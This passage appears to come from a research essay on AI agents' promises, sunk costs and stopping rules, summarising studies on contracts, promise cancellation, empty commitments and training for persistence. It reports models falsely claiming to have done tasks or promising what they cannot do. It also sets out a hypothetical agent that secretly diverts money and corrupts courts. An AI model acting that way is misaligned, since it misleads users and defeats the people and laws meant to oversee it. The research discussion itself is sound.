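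When the researchers left the agreement in ordinary language and had another model interpret it at each step, both players finished on only 46% of those boards. These contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, and neither kind usually covered enough for both players to finish. But players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, and often gave the contract as their reason for refusing. An incomplete contract can therefore leave agents worse off than no contract.

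On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised that player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the other player's. The other player would have little reason to sign if they foresaw this.

Automatic enforcement, like Ulysses's ropes, works even on an agent that doesn't care about keeping its word. But someone has to anticipate what the contract should cover, and language models aren't yet reliable at this. When Sajja and colleagues had models negotiate catering contracts with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of nine pairings reached terms that benefited both sides on average. The models rarely included clauses for things going wrong.

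### Who can cancel a promise

An agent that kept every promise would also be a bad partner, because the person it had made a promise to could never release it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant in a team's chat channel promises Alice that it will, for example, book a room once an agenda is final. Someone then tells it not to. Alice is the creditor, the person to whom the assistant owes the booking, so only she, someone she has authorized, or someone given the right by the operator's policy may cancel the promise.

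The table shows how often each of six models went wrong when it had no policy about who could cancel.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had canceled | Kept a promise the creditor had canceled | Dropped a promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
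| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column matters because a model that forgets its promises will seem to obey anyone who cancels them. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had canceled them, so its 61% probably reflects forgetting. The last column also includes hints and messages from bots, which GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with the creditor. But when a colleague directly told the model to drop the promise, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 89%.

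The smaller models typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation and said they wouldn't book the room, but then booked it when the agenda was ready. They seem to have mostly lost track of what had happened, rather than honored their promises too rigidly. Adding a reminder of the cancellation to a note of who was owed the promise lowered the rate of such mistakes from 63% to 24% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 74% to 32% for Gemma. An agent that valued carrying out its promises for their own sake would have gone ahead despite the reminder.

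The larger models kept track of cancellations but didn't check who had the right to make them. A one-paragraph policy explaining who can cancel a promise raised the share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly from 50% to 81%, but did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out canceled promises. Wei and colleagues also had five of the models keep a written list of their promises and any changes to them. Without the policy, the models recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them and acted on those records. With both the list and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

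Making these agents more persistent would therefore not fix the problem. It might stop them from dropping Alice's booking when a colleague tells them to, but it might also make them ignore Alice when she cancels it herself. To respect her claim, an agent has to know whether she still wants the room and who else may decide for her.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Agents also make promises they can't keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when you write to it might agree to remind you tomorrow morning to pay the rent, but it can't send the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind. Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, promised something they couldn't do or claimed they had already done it in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, but it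 was also the model that judged the responses.

Even with a scheduler that could send reminders, every model sometimes promised a reminder without scheduling it. Telling the small models when they would run cut their failures by nearly half on requests they couldn't carry out, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Firmer instructions prevented most failures but also made the models refuse more requests they could have carried out. A better solution was to have a program check each reply and get the model to rewrite any that contained an empty promise.

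An agent that promises to send a reminder at nine tomorrow can't do so if it isn't running then, however much it cares about keeping its word. It has to schedule the reminder before the conversation ends or tell the user it can't send one. Once the reminder is scheduled, the user no longer has to rely on the agent's memory or good faith.

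## What training does to persistence, and whether to remove the tendency

Reminders and schedulers make an agent more dependable without changing its model, whereas training changes the model and can make the agent more or less persistent even when nobody intends that. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied this in terminal agents, which work on a computer by typing commands. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,400 records of a larger model completing such tasks. Different versions learned from roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each record. Each version then tried every task in a benchmark eight times.

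| Tokens of each record used in training | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Repairing an old Fortran build | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Writing a simple web scraper | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| A task in the text editor Vim | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
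| Average rounds per run on the Vim task | 28.3 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 23.1 |

Dang and colleagues describe a shift from giving up early at 4K, through useful persistence at 12K, to over-persistence at 16K. Some of their evidence is good. The Fortran build has to fail before an agent can repair it, and only the 16K version usually succeeded. On the web scraper, the 4K version sometimes saw the bug but dismissed it as acceptable, and the 16K version sometimes broke a working script while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. Across all tasks, successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds at 12K and 12.7 at 16K, but the 16K version had no more successes.

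The Vim task, which the paper uses as an example of over-persistence, is weaker evidence. The 8K version solved it in 5 of 8 attempts and the 16K version in 3 of 8. Two models that each had a 50% chance of solving a task would differ by two or more successes in about 45% of eight-attempt comparisons, and Dang and colleagues treat gaps of one or two as noise. The 12K version did worst, although it supposedly had the best balance, and the 4K version, which supposedly gives up early, took the most rounds.

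None of this measures a sunk-cost weight, because the researchers didn't vary what an agent had spent. Imitation is a simpler explanation, since longer excerpts show the larger model carrying on after more errors. Every record ends with a completed task, so the excerpts probably contain few examples of sensibly giving up.

Training on long records also doesn't seem to make long runs unavoidable. When Dang and colleagues trained a model first on 8K excerpts and then on selected 16K ones, it succeeded 126 times, and its completed runs averaged 10.7 rounds. When the second stage used all the long records, the model succeeded 123 times, so most of the improvement came from training in two stages rather than from the selection.

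### Teaching a model when to stop

An agent may carry on simply because it overestimates its chances. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five leading models and asked them at each step how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping a run once the model called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

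A small Qwen model's accuracy in judging whether a task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. Better forecasts are enough to make a forward-looking agent stop sooner, but an agent with a large λ might forecast failure correctly and continue anyway.

A developer can also let a separate program decide when to stop a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activity as early as the first round. Their program ends runs it predicts will fail, and the user can set it to let, say, 90% of the runs that would succeed continue.

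*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses such forecasts in a rule that matches the textbook one. A model should stop reasoning once the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0.3, it should stop when its chance of answering correctly drops below 30%, however much it has already written.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, applied a different rule to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many attempts, called episodes. Standard algorithms usually run each episode to its end, even when the agent is stuck somewhere it has been many times before. The new method, LEAST, ends unpromising episodes early so that the agent can start again. It uses the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come, known as a Q-value. At each step, LEAST finds the median Q-value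 at the same step in recent episodes, and ends the current episode if

current Q-value < *w* × recent median.

The weight *w* is the usual size of the learning signal at that step divided by its present size. A large signal suggests that the agent still has something to learn, so *w* falls and the episode is more likely to continue. Suppose the recent median is 50 and the current Q-value is 40. With an ordinary learning signal, *w* is 1 and LEAST ends the episode. If the signal is twice its usual size, *w* is 0.5, the threshold drops to 25 and the episode goes on. (When the median is negative, LEAST divides by *w* instead.)

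Three standard algorithms learned to control simulated robots faster with LEAST and reached higher final scores, though the scores also varied more between runs. On one task where the agent sees only images, the agent learned about 30% faster with LEAST. In mazes with long dead ends, the agent's score without LEAST fell to about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer, while its score with LEAST hardly changed.

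The paper calls the habit of finishing every episode a sunk cost fallacy, but the habit is part of how the algorithm gathers training data, not a preference of the trained agent. The ordinary agent finishes because it has no way to stop, and its Q-values count only future rewards. LEAST's rule would also work poorly for tasks that nobody can restart. An episode with a Q-value of 40 still has an expected reward, and LEAST abandons it because the agent will probably learn more from a fresh attempt. A firm that dropped every project with below-median prospects would lose many profitable ones.

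Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias in language models directly, but report no separate result for sunk costs. Telling models to think carefully and consider only objective facts lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for judgment biases as a group. On mental accounting, their closest test to a sunk-cost question, it lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 16.8%.

They also tried steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. This reduced judgment biases by 27.9% on average in two models. However, steering in random directions worked about as well, so the method may just disturb the model without finding anything specific to bias. Llama kept its abilities, but this was tested with steering 26 times weaker than the setting used for its part of the 27.9% average. The weaker steering lowered its bias score by only 0.06. Qwen, steered more strongly, lost an average of 19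 percentage points across 25 tests of ability.

Training agents to stop sooner could also go too far. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents chose to end 65.6% of their runs on one benchmark, typically after using about a third of the budget. They tended to stop just after submitting work, and the more recently they had improved, the more likely they were to stop. A good stopping rule would usually do the reverse, since recent progress is a reason to expect more.

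### The case for removal

All these methods change when an agent stops, but the dispute about sunk costs is about continuing because of what has already been spent. Some models may have little of this tendency to remove. Bose found almost no effect of past spending in written scenarios, and the reluctance to switch after a dead-end history has other likely causes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that a record of a failed action made small agents more likely to write the same action again. It traces this to the form of the record, which developers can change without retraining the model, and leaves open whether training could remove the effect. Still, a model could learn from human writing to honor sunk costs, or a developer could train it to, so we can ask whether that would be desirable.

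The most obvious objection to giving weight to sunk costs is that it makes an agent accept avoidable losses, which can grow quickly if the agent doesn't foresee its own bias. People usually bear the losses when they honor a sunk cost, but an AI agent's losses fall on its owner. The owner may have good reasons to care about the past. For example, a widow might want to finish her husband's book even if hardly anyone will read it. But she can give that goal to a forward-looking agent, which doesn't need any attachment of its own to the hours it has spent.

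The weight also makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose an agent is buying custom software in stages. It has paid 60, and the last stage is worth 40 to it. A forward-looking agent will pay up to 40 for that stage. With a λ of 0.25, stopping carries a penalty of 15, so the agent will pay up to 55. A supplier who knows this can quote low prices for the early stages and a high one for the last. In the hold-up model, too, the investor protects her return by being prepared to walk away.

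People who want AI agents to be credible also have better tools than a dislike of waste, such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, which typically bind each party only if enough others join. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a standard, proposed in February 2026, under which a client pays in advance and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client.

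*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further by having a small program check every action before it happens. In its example, an agent has to arrange a visa and three nights in hotels rated at least 7, spend no more than 2,000 and share personal details only with the consulate. The agent must supply a proof that each action obeys these terms, and the program blocks the action if the proof is wrong. The program releases the escrow when the agent proves it has met the goal, or refunds it if the agent hasn't done so by the deadline. An agent with a λ of zero can make this commitment as firmly as any other.

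### When the substitutes are missing

Such devices work best when the parties can state exactly what they want. A program can check that a hotel has a rating of 7, but it can't easily check whether a report is insightful, so someone both sides trust has to judge it. For a small favor, such as booking a room for a colleague, setting up an escrow could be more trouble than the promise is worth.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes similar limits on the other substitutes. Legal contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce. Reputation works only if others can observe what an agent does and the agent cares enough about future business. Partners can inspect an agent's code, but they may not see all of it, and someone may change it afterwards.

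Reputation is also weaker if agents can easily replace their identities, as *Tempting the Agent* explains. Suppose an agent can gain 50 by cheating a customer, and its good name earns it an extra 5 on each job. If a new identity needs 20 jobs to win the same trust, cheating costs the agent 100 in lost earnings, so it stays honest. If a new identity needs only four jobs, cheating costs 20, so the agent gains by cheating. A record of past conduct is therefore useful only with a lasting identity, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

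Even a commitment device that works perfectly can do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also helps with extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave people without recourse when something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, which would make mistakes easier to undo but the commitments less binding.

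Contracts between people or firms can also fail if the AI agents that carry them out are unwilling to honor them. Suppose two companies racing to build very advanced AI agree to take safety precautions and share the profits. One of them then builds an agent that aims to enrich the company's shareholders and is willing to break the law. The agent could secretly earn money outside the company and send it straight to the shareholders, where the other company could not easily claim it. It could also corrupt the courts meant to enforce the agreement. If the other company foresees this, it may never sign.

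If both companies could show that their agents would obey the law and honor the agreement, they would have more reason to sign. This argument supports training agents to respect legal obligations and giving outsiders a way to check that they do. It doesn't support a sunk-cost weight, because a company that fears losing its share of the profits gains nothing from knowing that its rival's agent is reluctant to abandon projects.

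A better argument for keeping some regard for the past is that nobody can rely on an agent that reopens every settled question. Suppose a programming agent has chosen between two equally good designs, and switching to the other would lose 5 units of value. One day in four, its estimates wrongly rate the other design 10 units better. If it always acts on its latest estimate, it will switch about five times in 20 working days and lose about 25 units. Colleagues who built on its earlier choice will lose more.

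But the agent doesn't need a sunk-cost weight to avoid this. It could recognize that its estimates are unreliable, or reopen the question only when the other design looks better by more than 10. It should also count the burden that starting again would put on its colleagues, because that burden is still in the future. The right threshold depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many people rely on the plan, so an agent may have little reason to keep a design nobody else uses, even if it has spent a lot on it.

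The weight on past spending is easier to defend as a temporary remedy for some other fault. An agent that gives up too readily might do better with a penalty for stopping, just as the tempted farmer does better when the remaining work feels light. Removing the penalty without correcting the fault could make the agent worse. But a fixed penalty would probably work better than one based on past spending, because the agents in *Long-Horizon Scaling* often stopped early, when little had been spent and the penalty would still be small.

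### Can training separate the two?

The middle position is to train agents to keep their promises but give no weight to effort already spent. This is coherent because only a promise gives someone else a claim on what the agent does. It would take experiments to find out whether training can teach a model this difference, and none seems to have trained one disposition and measured its effect on the other.

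Results from existing models hint that persistent agents don't necessarily keep their promises. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most reluctant to give up their nets in the fishing game, yet both usually broke their word after announcing the cheap dish in Shi and colleagues' restaurant game. Their persistence may have been mere repetition, and the announcements were weak promises. But if so, developers have even less reason to expect that making agents stubborn will make them reliable.

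Wei and colleagues provide the closest evidence that specific changes can target different errors, though they used prompts rather than training. Qwen3.8-27B dropped promises on the word of someone with no right to release them 64% of the time, and adding one sentence stating who can release a promise reduced this to 37%. The same sentence hardly changed how often smaller models carried out canceled promises, the error that reminders had reduced.

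Making a model more careful about keeping promises can make it worse at letting go of canceled ones. With a fuller policy about who could cancel, GPT-6 Luna wrongly dropped 24% of promises instead of 58%, but it carried out 49% of properly canceled ones instead of 21%. The experiment didn't vary how much work the agent had already done, so it can't show what would happen to a sunk-cost weight.

Other research gives some reason to think training can instill a narrow disposition. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to give blackmailers a less damaging target by making a model respond to threats against a harmless substitute as it would to threats against something important. Further training on examples often worked better than careful prompting, and a model learned more from its own text than from a stronger model's. But responding to a new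 kind of threat is a different problem from telling obligations apart from spent effort, because an obligation and spent effort can both lead an agent to finish the same job.

The training that helped with the Fortran repair in Dang and colleagues' study may also have encouraged pointless corrections elsewhere. A model rewarded for cutting its losses could likewise learn too broad a lesson. For example, it might refuse to pay a caterer for food already delivered because the delivery was in the past.

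A direct test would use jobs in which finishing costs the agent 5 more than stopping. The researcher would vary whether the customer still held the agent to its promise and whether it had spent 4 or 40. As in the experiment with document fees, an agent with a λ of 0.25 accepts a loss of 5 only after spending 40. Three kinds of agent would then behave differently:

| | Keeps promises, λ = 0 | Ignores promises, λ = 0.25 | Always cuts its losses |
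|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in force, 4 spent | Finishes | Stops | Stops |
| Promise in force, 40 spent | Finishes | Finishes | Stops |
| Customer has released it, 4 spent | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Customer has released it, 40 spent | Stops | Finishes | Stops |

The researcher could train one copy of a model on promises and releases, another on ignoring past costs, and a third on both, and compare all three with an untrained copy. The test jobs should look nothing like the training examples. Some should again be worth finishing, so that the researcher can detect agents that have only learned to quit.
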